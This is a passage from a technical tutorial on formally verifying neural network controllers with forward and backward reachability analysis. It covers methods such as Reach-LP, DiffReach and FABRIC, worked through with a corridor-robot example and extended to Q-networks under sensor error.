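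Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed for a realistic network, so most methods compute outer approximations. If an outer approximation passes the test, the true set does too, because the approximation contains it. If the outer approximation touches an avoid set, the system may be unsafe, or the result may be a false alarm because the system can never reach any of the overlapping states. Simulated trajectories give only an inner approximation, so they cannot rule out a collision.

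### One optimisation for each side of the next set

The method of Everett and colleagues, called Reach-LP, applies to controllers with continuous outputs, such as a force or a speed, and they did not test it on Q-networks. It assumes dynamics that are linear in the state *x* and the control *u*:

$$x_{t+1}=A_tx_t+B_tu_t+c_t+\omega_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^{\top}x_t+\nu_t,\qquad u_t=\pi(y_t)$$

The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* and the outside influence *c* are known. The process noise ω, such as a gust of wind, disturbs the motion, and the sensor noise ν disturbs the observation *y*. The distributions of both noises can be unknown, as long as each component has known limits.

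A speed controller for the corridor robot shows what the method has to achieve. At each step it shortens the distance by half the amount by which the reading exceeds one metre, *u* = 0.5 ReLU(*y* − 1). We first assume a perfect sensor and the same starting range, 1.4 to 1.6 metres, so the first control is between 0.2 and 0.3. Each distance *s* moves to 0.5*s* + 0.5, so the true range halves in width at each step, to [1.2, 1.3] and then [1.1, 1.15]. A simple analysis would subtract the largest control from the shortest distance and the smallest control from the longest, even though the robot's largest first step happens only from 1.6 metres and its smallest only from 1.4. The computed range therefore widens at each step, to [1.1, 1.4] and then [0.9, 1.35].

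Reach-LP avoids this by keeping the control as a function of the observation. It first runs CROWN over every observation that the current set allows. CROWN returns two affine functions (a linear function plus a constant) that enclose the controller:

$$\Phi y+\beta\;\le\;\pi(y)\;\le\;\Psi y+\alpha$$

The method then chooses a direction *aᵢ* and asks how far the next state can extend in that direction. If a larger value of some control component would push the state further along *aᵢ*, the method uses the upper function for that component, and otherwise the lower one. Call the selected slopes Υᵢ and the selected constants Γᵢ. Substituting them into the dynamics leaves an expression that is linear in the current state:

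$$\gamma_i=\max_{x\in\mathcal{X}_t}\;a_i\left(A_t+B_t\Upsilon_iC_t^{\top}\right)x\;+\;a_i\left(B_t(\Upsilon_i\nu^{*}+\Gamma_i)+c_t+\omega^{*}\right)$$

Here ν\* and ω\* are the permitted errors that push the next state furthest along *aᵢ*. If the current set 𝒳ₜ has flat sides (facets), the optimization is a linear program, and its solution fixes the position of one facet of the next set. Computing a box takes two linear programs per state variable. Adding facets in other directions gives a tighter set, but computing time grows in proportion to the number of facets. The completed set becomes the input for the next step.

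When the current set is a box or another ball of the kind used for observation errors, the closed form from the Q-value bounds can replace the solver. If *x̊* is its centre, ε its half-widths, *mᵢ* the row of numbers that multiplies *x* above and *nᵢ* the remaining constant, then

$$\gamma_i=m_i\mathring{x}+\lVert\epsilon\odot m_i\rVert_q+n_i,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For the speed controller, the ReLU is active throughout the starting range, so both affine functions equal 0.5*y* − 0.5. The multiplier is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the constant is 0.5. With a centre of 1.5 and a half-width of 0.1, the next set runs from 0.75 − 0.05 + 0.5 = 1.2 to 0.75 + 0.05 + 0.5 = 1.3, and this range is exact. In Everett and colleagues' timings, the closed form was more than ten times faster than the solver and gave identical sets.

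Actuators have limits, and clipping the control to those limits is another nonlinear operation. Reach-LP represents the clipping as two extra ReLU layers at the end of the network. CROWN relaxes these layers along with the rest, which can loosen the bounds somewhat.

### Where sensor noise enters

Sensor noise affects the calculation in two ways. The worst permitted error, multiplied by the controller's slope, appears in the constant. The noise also widens the range of observations over which CROWN must enclose the network, which can leave more ReLUs undecided.

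Suppose the speed controller's sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres. The controller halves this error, so each end of the next set moves outward by 0.05.

| Step | Set with a perfect sensor | Exact set with sensor noise | Reach-LP set with sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1.4, 1.6] | [1.4, 1.6] | [1.4, 1.6] |
| 1 | [1.2, 1.3] | [1.15, 1.35] | [1.15, 1.35] |
| 2 | [1.1, 1.15] | [1.025, 1.225] | [1.025, 1.225] |
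| 3 | [1.05, 1.075] | [0.963, 1.163] | [0.944, 1.163] |

Without noise, the width of the set shrinks towards zero. With noise, each step halves the existing width and adds 0.1, so the width stays at 0.2. Every later set is wider than it would be without noise because it retains part of the uncertainty from earlier errors, and the multiplier determines how much. If the multiplier were 1, the width would grow by 0.1 at every step, and if it were larger than 1, the width would grow exponentially.

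The gap at step three comes from the other effect. The readings now range from 0.925 to 1.325, which includes the bend in the ReLU at one metre. CROWN's upper line lies above the ReLU there, so the calculation allows slightly longer steps than the controller ever takes, and the lower end of the set falls to 0.944 instead of 0.963. The calculation for the next step then includes 0.944 as a possible distance. Over-approximation accumulates because each later calculation starts from a set that mixes reachable states with states added by earlier relaxations, and has no way to separate them.

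Process noise changes the next state directly, without first passing through the controller. If the wheels could slip by up to 0.02 metres per step, each end of the next set would move outward by a further 0.02 metres. For Gaussian noise, Everett again suggests a confidence interval instead of hard limits.

### Cutting up the starting set

Large starting sets loosen the bounds, and the remedy is again to split them. Everett and colleagues divide the starting set into cells, follow each cell separately through all the time steps, and take the union of the results at each step. The union is a valid outer approximation because every starting state belongs to some cell.

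The simplest version cuts the set into a uniform grid. A more selective version chooses its cuts by sampling, as for the Q-value bounds, but compares each cell's computed sets with simulated trajectories. It stops cutting a cell once those sets lie within the simulated range at every time step. The simulations only guide the cutting, so the result is sound even if they miss the most extreme trajectories.

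Partitioning multiplies the computing time by roughly the number of cells. It pays off for Reach-LP because a single run is so short.

### Tests of Reach-LP

Everett and colleagues compared their method with Reach-SDP, an earlier method that bounds the network using semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that takes more computation. They tested both on a double integrator, which has a position, a velocity and a control that sets the acceleration. They trained a network with two hidden layers of five ReLUs on 2,420 examples from a conventional controller, then computed five steps of reachable sets. The error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1.

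| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN, with network and dynamics analysed separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Guided interval bounds, with network and dynamics analysed separately | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP with 16 cells | 670.26 | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP with 16 cells | 0.263 | 34 |

In the headline result, Reach-LP with 16 cells was 5 times less conservative than Reach-SDP and took 150 times less computation, though the figures in the table give ratios of about 6 and 160. Only Reach-LP was partitioned in this comparison. When Reach-SDP also used 16 cells, it was the tighter method but took more than 11 minutes. The largest difference in the table is between analysing the network and dynamics separately and analysing them together. Both the separate analysis and Reach-LP use CROWN to bound the network, but Reach-LP keeps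 the link between state and control, which reduced the error by a factor of about 400 in similar time.

An error of 34 still means that the computed area was 35 times that of the sampled box. Whether such a set is tight enough depends on how much margin the specification leaves. Here the goal was a box extending 0.5 from zero in position and 0.25 in velocity, and the tighter sets were enough to verify a five-step reach-avoid specification.

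Reach-LP's speed advantage over Reach-SDP grew with network depth. For a network with ten hidden layers of five units each, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds and unpartitioned Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds. But that network has only 50 hidden units, fewer than one layer of the pedestrian Q-network.

Everett and colleagues also tested a simulated quadrotor with three position and three velocity variables. Its controller had two hidden layers of 32 units, trained to copy a conventional nonlinear controller. Sensor noise was at most 0.001 and process noise at most 0.005 in each of the six variables. Reach-LP took 0.11 seconds to compute 12 box-shaped sets covering 1.2 seconds of flight, and they enclosed the simulated states at each step. According to Everett and colleagues, Reach-SDP does not guarantee bounds on the worst-case noise.

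The largest test used a model of a component of the International Space Station with 270 state variables and three controls. Computing the reachable sets took about 25 seconds on a desktop computer. The published plot shows only two of the 270 variables, and the test had no safety specification to verify. It is therefore much stronger evidence about computing time than about whether the sets are precise enough to be useful.

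For dynamics with polynomial terms, Everett and colleagues replaced the linear program with a semidefinite one. They tested this on a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose restoring force includes the cube of its displacement. The reachable sets for six steps contained all the simulated states but were looser than those for linear systems, because the calculation had to relax the dynamics as well as the network.

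### Splitting the set for a Q-network

A Q-network has continuous outputs, but the controller reduces them to a choice. As the reading passes 1.25 metres, the robot's movement jumps from 0 to 0.3 metres, and one pair of straight lines cannot follow a jump closely. The set therefore has to be split according to which action can win where. If *F*(*x*, *a*) is the next state after taking action *a* in state *x*, the exact recursion is

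$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1}=\bigcup_{a}\left\{F(x,a):\;x\in\mathcal{R}_t,\ a=\arg\max_b Q(y,b)\ \text{for some } y\in\mathcal{B}_p(x,\epsilon)\right\}$$

The analysis moves each state under every action that the network could choose given some permitted observation. The regions for different actions can overlap, and with sensor noise they overlap around every switching point. In the corridor, the network can choose to advance at any distance above 1.15 metres and to wait at any distance up to 1.35 metres.

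Bounds on differences between Q-values make this calculation possible for larger networks. One can divide the reachable set into cells and enlarge each cell by the sensor error to get the observations possible from it. If the upper bound on one action's Q-value minus another's is negative for all of those observations, the controller cannot choose the first action in that cell. One then propagates the cell under each remaining action. A loose bound may leave in an action that the controller would never choose, which enlarges the next set, but it never excludes an action that the controller might choose.

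The analysis treats the starting interval in the corridor as a single cell. For readings of 1.3 or more, advancing is worth at least 0.1 more than waiting, so only advancing is possible. If the cells after that step are [1.1, 1.2] and [1.2, 1.3], both actions are possible in each. Advancing from the nearer cell gives [0.8, 0.9], which is slightly too pessimistic because a robot at exactly 1.1 metres cannot receive a reading above 1.2. The error does not grow, because at any distance up to 1.0 the reading is at most 1.1 and advancing is worth at least 0.3 less than waiting, so the analysis rules out another advance. Cells half as wide would give the exact limit of 0.85.

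The amount of computation this approach needs depends on how often more than one action remains possible. If all 11 actions of the pedestrian network remained possible everywhere, a single cell would become 11⁵, or about 161,000, cells after five steps. Merging cells limits their number but makes the set looser. In the corridor, the safety proof still holds after merging. Storing the second set as the single interval (0.85, 1.3] adds the unreachable distances between 1.0 and 1.1, but the lower limit remains 0.85 if the analysis still splits that interval by action at the next step.

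### A false collision alarm

Suppose the analysis checks only which actions are possible somewhere in the interval, then applies all of them to the whole interval. The first step is still exact, because advancing is the only possible action. At the second step both actions are possible, so the interval [1.1, 1.3] becomes [0.8, 1.3]. The new interval still contains distances at which the robot might advance, so the analysis also moves the robot forward from 0.8.

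| Step | Exact set | Both actions applied to the whole interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1.1, 1.3] | [1.1, 1.3] |
| 2 | (0.85, 1.0] ∪ [1.1, 1.3] | [0.8, 1.3] |
| 3 | unchanged | [0.5, 1.3] |
| 4 | unchanged | [0.2, 1.3] |
| 5 | unchanged | [−0.1, 1.3] |

By step five the computed set includes negative distances, which would mean a collision, although no sequence of permitted errors can cause one. The calculation is sound because the set contains every distance the robot could reach, but it doesn't track which action the robot takes at each distance. It therefore combines a short distance, where the robot always waits, with an advance that can happen only at a longer distance.

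Bounding the movement with sloping lines preserves some of that dependence. At the second step, the readings range from 1.0 to 1.4. A line that rises from 0 at a reading of 1.0 to 0.3 at a reading of 1.25 lies on or above the true movement throughout that range, and using it as the upper bound raises the lower bound on distance from 0.8 to 0.82. With a new line at each step, the lower bound still falls to 0.71 and then 0.61, but the false alarm occurs at step 15 instead of step 5, and splitting by action eliminates it.

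### Reachable sets for the cautious controller

Reachable sets also show how a controller that chooses by lower bounds, such as CARRL, behaves over time. With an assumed error of 0.1 metres, CARRL advances only when the reading is above 1.35 metres, which means the true distance is above 1.25 metres. The robot therefore ends its advance more than 0.95 metres from the obstacle, the same clearance that the ordinary Q-network has with a perfect sensor.

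The cost appears at the other end of the set. A robot 1.4 metres away can now receive a reading of 1.3 and wait, and unfavourable readings can hold it anywhere up to 1.45 metres. After two steps the possible distances are

$$(0.95,\,1.0]\;\cup\;[1.1,\,1.3]\;\cup\;[1.4,\,1.45]$$

and this set does not change afterwards. Suppose the specification requires the robot to get within 1.3 metres of the obstacle and never to come closer than 0.9. The ordinary Q-network satisfies the first requirement and violates the second, while CARRL does the reverse.

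A reachable set contains every state that can occur, however unlikely. An adversary choosing the sensor errors could keep a robot at 1.4 metres indefinitely, but if the errors are uniform and independent at each step, the robot waits there with probability one quarter and has about a one in a thousand chance of still being there after five steps.

### Taylor models and parallel reachability

Even when an analysis preserves the link between state and control, it can lose the links between state variables. Suppose a system with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step. An upright square of possible states keeps its area as it rotates, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice the area. If the method replaces the set with such a box at every step, the area doubles each time and is 1,024 times too large after ten steps. Researchers call this the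 wrapping effect, and it occurs even in linear systems with no neural network.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, reduce this loss by representing the set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial misses. Their simplest form is

$$F(z)=c+Az\oplus I$$

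where *z* lists normalised starting coordinates and time, *c* is the centre, *A* is a matrix and *I* is the remainder interval. The symbol ⊕ means that any value in the interval may be added. Two state variables that depend on the same coordinate in *z* keep that connection, so a square that turns remains a turned square. A second form adds a limited quadratic term, the product of time and *z*. Full Taylor models can have a very large and varying number of terms. Shen and Chou keep the arrays at a fixed size so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once.

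Their tool, DiffReach, also covers continuous-time motion, where a differential equation describes the system between decisions. For each short time step, it builds a polynomial approximation by Picard iteration, which repeatedly integrates the dynamics along the current approximation. It then proposes a remainder interval and repeats the iteration with that interval included. If the resulting remainder fits inside the proposed one, the enclosure is valid and the tool can tighten it. Otherwise, it enlarges the interval and tries again.

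DiffReach bounds the neural networks with a version of CROWN modified so that the upper and lower functions have the same slope and differ only by a constant. A pair of parallel bounds is already a linear Taylor model, so it can be used directly in the dynamics. For a neural controller, DiffReach bounds the control at the start of each control interval, holds it constant, and computes the motion over several smaller time steps. Shen and Chou report that earlier tools with a similar structure typically converted the set into plain intervals before applying CROWN, which discards the dependencies that the Taylor model kept.

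#### Speed and tightness

For discrete-time dynamics, Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with CROWN applied jointly to all ten steps of a randomly initialised network. CROWN's sets were slightly tighter because it kept the dependencies between steps across the whole sequence, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster. For a quadrotor in continuous time, they compared DiffReach with immrax, a toolbox based on interval arithmetic. Immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much looser, and up to 95 per cent of them had infinite volume.

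The largest system was a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables, in which a spring-like force pulled each aircraft towards the centre of the group. With initial errors of 0.05 in position and velocity, DiffReach computed reachable sets for 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in about 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, these sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those found by simulating 100,000 samples. Samples can miss extreme states, so the true excess may be smaller.

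The computed sets were looser for a simulated arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. After 100 steps, the sampled positions of the arm's tip spanned a region 0.48 wide and 0.63 high, while the computed region was 0.84 by 1.23. Cutting the starting set into 512 cells reduced the computed region to 0.74 by 0.90 and still took under 0.4 seconds in total. The arm has fewer variables than the swarm, so the number of variables alone does not determine how tight the sets will be.

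Reachable sets were harder to bound tightly over longer horizons. Shen and Chou extended their quadrotor tests to five times the original length and measured the ratio of computed volume to sampled volume. For a learned discrete-time model, the median ratio rose from 1.3 to 1.9. For a neural controller in continuous time, it rose from 1.9 to 18.6, and 42 per cent of the trajectories produced sets of infinite volume. Splitting the uncertainty in the aircraft's three orientation angles into eight cells reduced these figures to 6.2 and 24 per cent. The ratios exclude the infinite sets, so they understate how often the method failed to give a useful answer.

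#### Training and planning with reachable sets

DiffReach is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in a network's weights would alter the size of the reachable sets. Shen and Chou add a penalty for large sets to the usual training objective. To keep training stable, they begin with single-step predictions and large initial errors, then lengthen the horizon and shrink the errors towards their target. The penalty produced much tighter sets with a slight loss of ordinary accuracy on a quadrotor and on a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped object.

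They also use the sets for planning. The planner samples many action sequences, computes a reachable set for each, and penalises those whose sets are large or enter an unsafe region. In simulation, this made little difference under small disturbances. Planning with reachable sets and penalty-trained models succeeded more often than ordinary planning with ordinary models under large disturbances, especially for the quadrotor.

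Shen and Chou ran the pushing task on a Kuka robot arm, where the planner updated about ten times a second, or five with an extra refinement step. They describe this evaluation as qualitative, so it shows that the computation is fast enough for that task but provides no measured collision or success rate. The guarantees apply to the learned model of the motion, and the real object can move differently. Shen and Chou suggest adding a calibrated bound on the model's error to the sets.

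None of these tests used a Q-network, and Shen and Chou say that systems with abrupt changes, such as contact between objects, remain difficult. A Q-network's switch between actions is also abrupt. However, their planner already computes reachable sets for action sequences fixed in advance. An analysis that splits the set into cells by action could use the same calculation for each cell, because each cell has a fixed action and the switch is no longer part of the dynamics.

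## Proofs that work backward from a collision or goal set

A forward reachable set covers one set of starting states, so a different starting set needs a new calculation. Designers often know where the obstacle is but not where the robot will start. In that case, they can begin with the unsafe set and work backward to find every state that leads into it.

Suppose the Q-network robot has the same 0.1-metre sensor error as before and must stay at least 0.9 metres from the obstacle. An advance of 0.3 metres breaks that limit only from a distance below 1.2 metres, and the robot can advance only from a distance above 1.15, so the dangerous strip is between 1.15 and 1.2 metres. The robot can enter that strip only by advancing from between 1.45 and 1.5 metres, which it can enter only from between 1.75 and 1.8, and so on. The forward analysis showed that a robot starting between 1.4 and 1.6 metres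 away can end up at 0.86, and the backward analysis traces that risk to the starts between 1.45 and 1.5.

If the limit were 0.85 metres, the robot could break it only by advancing from below 1.15 metres, which it never does. The backward calculation would then stop after one step and prove that the robot never breaks the limit, whatever safe distance it starts from and however many steps it takes.

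### Some control, or this controller

Everett and colleagues define two sets of states that lead to a target set 𝒯. The backreachable set contains every state from which some permitted control reaches the target in one step. The backprojection set contains the states from which the given controller π reaches it. For linear dynamics with control limits 𝒰, they are

$$\mathcal{R}_{-1}=\{x:\;Ax+Bu+c\in\mathcal{T}\ \text{for some } u\in\mathcal{U}\}$$

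$$\mathcal{P}_{-1}=\{x:\;Ax+B\pi(x)+c\in\mathcal{T}\}$$

In the corridor, every distance below 1.2 metres is in the backreachable set of the unsafe region, because an advance from there would end below 0.9 metres. But a robot at 1.0 metre always waits, so that distance is not in the backprojection set. The backreachable set doesn't depend on the network, so it is useful before anyone has trained a controller, but it is usually far too large to prove much about a trained one.

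### Why a network cannot run in reverse

For many systems without neural networks, a change of variables turns a forward calculation into a backward one. ReLU networks prevent this because they discard information. The speed controller from the forward analysis moves the robot by 0.5 ReLU(*y* − 1), so an output of zero could have come from any reading of one metre or less. Tracing such outputs back through several layers can produce infinitely large sets.

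Weight matrices cause a separate problem, since many have no inverse. A unit that adds its two inputs outputs 1 for 0 and 1, but also for 100 and −99. The last layer of the pedestrian Q-network turns 64 numbers into 11, so many inputs to that layer must give the same Q-values. Some researchers have designed invertible networks, but a method that required them would exclude most existing controllers.

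### Running the network forward inside a box

Everett and colleagues avoid inversion with a three-step calculation that assumes linear dynamics, no noise and perfect observations. To illustrate it in the corridor, we give the speed controller a perfect sensor and a top speed of 0.5 metres per time step, and set the target to distances from 0.9 to 1.1 metres.

The first step computes a box around the backreachable set without using the network, by solving two linear programs per state variable. The box runs from 0.9 metres, where a stationary robot could already be, to 1.6 metres, where a robot moving at full speed could have come from.

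Next, it relaxes the network over that box. Everett and colleagues use CROWN, but this example uses Fast-Lin because its parallel lines make the arithmetic easier to follow. The box includes the ReLU's bend at one metre, and the lines bound the control between 0.43(*s* − 1) and 0.43(*s* − 0.9).

Finally, the calculation keeps only the states that reach the target for every control value between those lines. The next distance lies between 0.57*s* + 0.39 and 0.57*s* + 0.43, and both bounds must fall between 0.9 and 1.1. This holds for distances from 0.9 to 1.175 metres. The true backprojection set runs from 0.9 to 1.2, so the result is an inner approximation. With more state variables, the same requirement gives a list of linear inequalities, which describe a set with flat sides. For a longer horizon, that set becomes the target for the preceding step.

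### Goals need inner sets and obstacles need outer ones

If π_L and π_U are the lower and upper functions that enclose the controller, the inner and outer approximations differ by a single word:

$$\text{inner}=\{x:\;Ax+Bu+c\in\mathcal{T}\ \text{for every } u\in[\pi_L(x),\pi_U(x)]\}$$

$$\text{outer}=\{x:\;Ax+Bu+c\in\mathcal{T}\ \text{for some } u\in[\pi_L(x),\pi_U(x)]\}$$

In both cases, the calculation covers only states inside the backreachable box. In the corridor example, the outer set runs from 0.9 to 1.25 metres.

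If the target is a goal, every starting state must lie in the inner set. A robot that starts at 1.23 metres is inside the outer set, but it moves to 1.115 and misses the goal. If the target is a hazard, such as a wet patch on the floor, every starting state must lie outside the outer set. A robot that starts at 1.19 metres is outside the inner set, but it moves to 1.095 and enters the hazard. Swapping the two sets invalidates either proof, even when the arithmetic is correct.

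An inner approximation can also be empty when the true set is not, so an empty one does not show whether the controller can reach the goal. Suppose the target runs from 0.9 to 0.93 metres. The speed controller never moves the robot at those distances, so a robot that starts in the target stays there. But the box now runs from 0.9 to 1.43 metres, and the relaxation over it leaves a band of possible next distances 0.04 metres wide. That is wider than the 0.03-metre target, so no state can be verified and the inner approximation is empty.

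Cutting the box into pieces can help. Two equal pieces still fail here, but four give an inner set from 0.9 to 0.92 metres. Cutting only the target would make the proof harder in this example, because the band would have to fit inside an even narrower piece.

Everett and colleagues saw such gaps when they computed one-step backprojection sets for their double integrator. When they divided the target into a 2 × 2 grid, some cells had empty inner sets. Finer grids, up to 16 × 16, covered much more of the target. They simulated random points from the inner sets for one step, and every point landed in the target, as the proof requires.

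### Outer sets over many steps

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, adapted the calculation to collision avoidance. The inequalities for inner sets must hold for every control between CROWN's two bounds, so they cannot give outer sets. Rober and colleagues instead treat the control as a free variable between those bounds and solve two linear programs for each state variable, which gives a box around the backprojection set. Their algorithm, BReach-LP, repeats this calculation at each time step.

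Over-approximation accumulates here too, because each box becomes the target for the next step back. A second algorithm, ReBReach-LP, refines the boxes with further linear programs. It made them up to 88 per cent less conservative with little extra computation.

Rober and colleagues tested the approach on a simplified model of a ground robot approaching an obstacle. The robot passes on one side or the other depending on where it starts. A single convex forward set that covers both routes also covers the obstacle between them, so the forward tools they tried could not certify safety. The backward sets did not intersect the starting set, which proved that the robot would avoid the obstacle. Much of the backward method's advantage comes from the convex shape of the forward sets, and splitting the starting set into smaller pieces could reduce that advantage.

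Working backward can also include states that never occur in practice. An obstacle's position doesn't limit the robot's speed, and at an extreme speed the robot could hit the obstacle from very far away. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, therefore require the user to supply an operating region that contains all plausible earlier states. If that region is too small, the proof can leave out a real route to a collision.

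The same paper introduces HyBReach-LP, a compromise between the two earlier algorithms, and extends the approach to nonlinear dynamics by enclosing each nonlinear function between piecewise-linear bounds and representing the ReLUs exactly with binary variables. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) adds a new way of partitioning the sets and gives an example in which a ground vehicle must avoid two obstacles over two seconds.

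Another refinement, DRIP, uses each outer set as the region over which to relax the network next. In the corridor example, the outer set first ends at 1.25 metres. Without any cutting, relaxing the controller again over 0.9 to 1.25 metres lowers that end to 1.211, and a further round lowers it to 1.203, close to the true 1.2.

### Meeting in the middle

Forward and backward bounds both tend to loosen as the number of steps grows. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) divide the horizon into *F* forward steps from the starting set and *B* backward steps from the target. A proof that the system reaches a goal requires the outer forward set at step *F* to lie inside the inner backward set. A proof that it avoids a collision requires that none of the forward sets touch the unsafe set and that the last one also miss every outer backward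 set.

With disturbances, a single state can have several possible successors, so Akinwande and colleagues separate states that must reach a target from states that may reach it. A robot controlled by the Q-network at 1.18 metres may go below 0.9 metres, but it may also wait if the reading is low. Its state is therefore in the "may" set, which collision proofs need, but not in the "must" set, which goal proofs need. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier outline of the strategy, used the "must" definition for both kinds of proof. Taken literally, this would mean that the robot at 1.18 metres counts as safe. However, the outline's optimisation lets the disturbance vary freely, so it actually bounds the "may" set.

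#### Outer sets for nonlinear systems

For outer sets, Akinwande and colleagues' DRiPy algorithm extends DRIP to nonlinear dynamics. They compared it with Rober and colleagues' HyBReach-MILP over five backward steps on three simulated systems: a cart (TORA), a car with four state variables (Unicycle), and an aircraft's orientation with six state variables (Attitude). These are the results for the medium-sized controllers.

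| System | HyBReach-MILP, seconds | HyBReach-MILP, volume | DRiPy, seconds | DRiPy, volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 | 0.139 | 5.2 | 0.041 |
| Unicycle | 4,981 | 1,700 | 125 | 42 |
| Attitude | 1,903 | 373,000 | 1,060 | 125 |

DRiPy's set for Attitude has about 3,000 times less volume, which makes the box only about 3.8 times narrower in each of the six variables. HyBReach-MILP also often hit the limit of 900 seconds per solver call on the two harder systems, so its volumes there partly reflect unfinished calculations.

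#### Inner sets by trial and proof

The inner algorithms pick a candidate box inside the outer set and then compute an outer forward set from it. If that forward set lies inside the target, the box is a valid inner approximation, regardless of how the search found it. SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre. CRISP samples points, keeps those that reach the target, and fits the largest box it can within their convex hull. CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains none of the points that failed to reach the target.

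BURNS, an earlier method that Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented, found larger inner sets than theirs on TORA but no usable set on the two harder systems. CRISP found usable sets on all three systems. For the medium-sized Attitude controller, CRISP took about 95 minutes, while SHARP took more than five hours and found a smaller set.

#### Time for the whole proof

The benefit of combining both directions also varied. The last column below adds the times of the two FABRIC runs, because one forward analysis checks both the goal and the unsafe set. Times are in seconds, again for the medium-sized controllers.

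| System | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, collision | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Attitude | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

FABRIC more than halved the total time for Unicycle, but nearly doubled it for Attitude and took over seven times as long on TORA. Its backward part covered only three of Unicycle's 50 steps and two of Attitude's ten. Akinwande and colleagues chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand and left automating that choice to future work, so a user can't yet tell in advance whether combining the two will save time.

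### Controllers with memory

The methods so far assume that the control depends only on the current state. A recurrent network also carries a hidden state from earlier steps, so the same observation can lead to different controls. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, handle this by computing a set of pairs, each containing a starting state and the state reached from it after *t* steps. Restricting the starting states gives a forward reachable set, and restricting the later states to a target gives a backward reachable set without running the network in reverse.

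Zhang and Xu store the pairs as a hybrid zonotope, a set defined by continuous and binary variables with linear constraints. The result is exact for ReLU networks, but each undecided ReLU adds a binary variable at every step, so ten undecided units over five steps would add 50. To limit this growth, the user sets a maximum number of binary variables. The method keeps the exact form for the ReLUs whose triangular relaxations have the largest areas and relaxes the rest. Raising the limit never makes the sets larger, and they become exact once the limit covers every undecided unit.

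Their formulation represents the physical system as a recurrent network that approximates the real dynamics, so "exact" refers to that model. The network in their example of the limit's effect has one layer of ten hidden units.

### What a Q-network would need

None of these tests used a Q-network. Everett, Rober, Akinwande and their colleagues all analysed controllers with continuous outputs. Rober and colleagues mention an earlier method by Bak and a co-author that divides the state space into small cells and does not cover continuous outputs. It therefore suits discrete advisories, such as those in aircraft collision avoidance, but it adds a preprocessing step that can change the network's behaviour.

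As in the forward analysis, one can treat each action separately, tracing the target back under that action and then using bounds on differences between Q-values to find where the network could choose it. For the 0.9-metre limit, an advance would break the limit from safe distances between 0.9 and 1.2 metres. The network can advance from some of these distances, so the analysis cannot discard the whole range. Splitting the range at 1.05 metres and again at 1.125 metres rules out everything below 1.125, because no reading from there exceeds 1.225 metres and waiting still has the higher Q-value at those readings. The remaining piece contains the strip from 1.15 to 1.2 metres, where the network can actually advance.

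A solver with binary variables could avoid these cuts. For each action, it would need linear constraints requiring that action's Q-value to be at least as high as every other's (ten constraints per action for the pedestrian network). The number of boxes could still multiply with each step, as it can in the forward direction. For a goal proof, a cell would count only if every action the network might choose there led into the target.

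Sensor errors need separate treatment. Everett and Rober's backward methods assume perfect observations, and FABRIC's disturbances affect the motion rather than the controller's observations. A sound extension would have to test the Q-values at every observation the sensor could produce in each state. In the corridor, an analysis that assumed a perfect sensor would miss the dangerous strip entirely.

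## Statistical guarantees on total reward under repeated observation errors

Suppose the Q-network robot starts 1.48 metres from the obstacle and reads that distance correctly. As before, it advances 0.3 metres whenever a reading exceeds 1.25 metres, and any reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. Coming closer than 0.9 metres ends the run with a reward of −0.25, and all other rewards are 0. The robot advances to 1.18 metres. If its later readings are also correct, it stays there, so the Q-value of the first advance is 0. Advancing has the same Q-value from every distance between 1.38 and 1.58 metres, so even an exact lower bound over the error set is 0. But if the second reading is 1.28 metres, the robot advances to 0.88 metres and the run ends with a reward of −0.25.

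The bound does not include this loss because a Q-value, even the optimal Q*, is the reward that follows when the controller observes every later state correctly. Taking the minimum over the error set accounts only for an error in the current observation.

### A decision process with an adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, modelled control under repeated observation errors as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probability *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) of each next state. The state-adversarial version adds a set *B*(*s*) of observations that an adversary may show the controller in state *s*. The adversary ν picks one of them, ν(*s*), and the controller π takes action *a* with probability π(*a*|ν(*s*)).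 The next state is then drawn from *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*), where *s* is the true state. They assumed that the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

If the controller and the adversary are both fixed, they act together like a single ordinary controller. The expected discounted reward from each state then satisfies a Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

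$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\nu(s))\Big(\bar r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\Big)$$

Here $\bar r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

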